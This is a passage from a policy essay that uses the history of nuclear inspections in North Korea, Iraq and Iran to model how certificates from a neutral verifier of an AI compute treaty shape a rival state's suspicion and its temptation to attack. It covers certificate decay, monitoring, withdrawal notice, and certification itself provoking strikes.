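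The finding was also narrow. The State Department acknowledged that construction was not far enough along for it to expect to see nuclear equipment (*US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999), and critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert the site later. The agreement collapsed after October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere.

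There is also no public evidence that the United States was about to bomb Kumchang-ri. It is generally hard to judge whether inspections prevent attacks, because a decision not to bomb may be recorded only in secret minutes. Counting the peaceful years after clean reports doesn't help much, because nobody was planning to attack most of the states that received them. Historians would need records in which leaders considered an attack and gave the inspectors' findings as their reason for rejecting it.

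George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that a 2007 American intelligence estimate had tied his hands on military action against Iran. The estimate judged that Iran had halted its work on weapons design in 2003. A reassuring assessment can therefore restrain a president, though this one came from his own agencies rather than a neutral certifier. It restrained him partly because it was public and he would have had to explain an attack that contradicted it. A neutral certificate might also restrain a government that has to justify itself to voters or allies, even if its leaders are not convinced.

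### How long a certificate stays useful

When inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the IAEA was confident that it had neutralised the country's nuclear program. It studied satellite images for the next four years but could not draw any conclusion about what Iraq was doing. A secret enrichment plant takes years to build, but A's chips could finish a forbidden training run in under six hours.

Suppose a clean certificate leaves B's suspicion at 5 per cent on 31 March, and that in each later month there is a chance *h* that a complying A starts to cheat. If B learns nothing more, its suspicion after *t* months is

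1 − 0.95(1 − *h*)^*t*

With a threshold of 10 per cent, the certificate stops holding B back after these periods:

| Chance each month that A starts to cheat | Time until an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5.4 months |
| 2 per cent | 2.7 months |
| 5 per cent | 1.1 months |

At 2 per cent a month, a certificate for January to March that came out on 30 April would lose its effect around 20 June. The next one would not be due until 30 July, so for about 40 days B would have a reason to attack a state that had passed every test. These monthly rates are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be.

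Technical progress can shorten the period further, because better algorithms let a cheat do more with the same chips and so increase the loss from a breach. If that loss doubled within a year, the threshold would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, and a certificate that only just met it at the start of the year would no longer do so at the end.

Continuous monitoring is the obvious way to keep a certificate from becoming out of date. Blix and ElBaradei expected to keep monitoring Iraq after it had disarmed, and Blix wanted the system to "sound an alarm" if Iraq revived a banned program. This was the best available answer to Cheney's fear that Iraq would rebuild when nobody was looking, but it was incomplete because Iraq could shut the monitors out, as it had in 1998.

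An alarm is useful only if B has time to respond before A finishes. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal set its limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. State A's agreement gives B almost no warning, because 120,000 chips can reach the limit of 10^24 operations so quickly. To stretch a forbidden run to about a month, A would have to keep its chips in separate groups of about 1,000, which would rule out a lot of legitimate work. If the limit were 10^26 operations, all 120,000 chips would need about 24 days to reach it at the slower speed. A stricter limit therefore leaves B more dependent on last quarter's certificate.

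A treaty could also require notice of withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. An AI treaty should therefore restart the full notice period with each new announcement, and keep the sensors running until the period ends. Notice would give the two governments time to negotiate, but it would also set a date after which B could see nothing, and B might decide to attack before then.

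### When the certificate itself provokes an attack

Certification can also prompt an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose B's suspicion is only 8 per cent, below the threshold for attacking. A then accepts a certifier with three possible answers and the error rates used earlier, under which 10 per cent of honest states receive "unable to conclude" and 2 per cent fail. B's suspicion rises to 21 per cent after "unable to conclude" and to 72 per cent after a failure. Both are above the threshold, so an honest A has a 12 per cent chance of giving B a reason to attack in the first quarter alone.

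In practice, B would probably ask for further checks before it attacked, and an agreement can encourage this by attaching a specific task and a deadline to every bad answer. Iraq met such a deadline under great pressure, when Blix gave it a date by which to start destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Inspectors had watched it destroy 34 of them by 7 March 2003. An agreement might similarly give A ten days to produce a missing log. A refusal need not lead to war either. The United States went on negotiating for months while North Korea kept the tunnels at Kumchang-ri closed.

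A hostile B might still use an unfavorable answer as an excuse to attack. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, one day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Attacks on that scale take months to prepare, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused the decision, though it may have made the attack easier to justify.

If the certifier's staff suddenly left A, A's generals might conclude that B was about to attack, and strike first. In both December 1998 and March 2003, UN inspectors left Iraq shortly before the bombing started. The certifier could reduce the risk by rotating its staff on published dates and explaining any other departure to both governments at once, but it would have no good explanation if B had privately warned it to get its people out.
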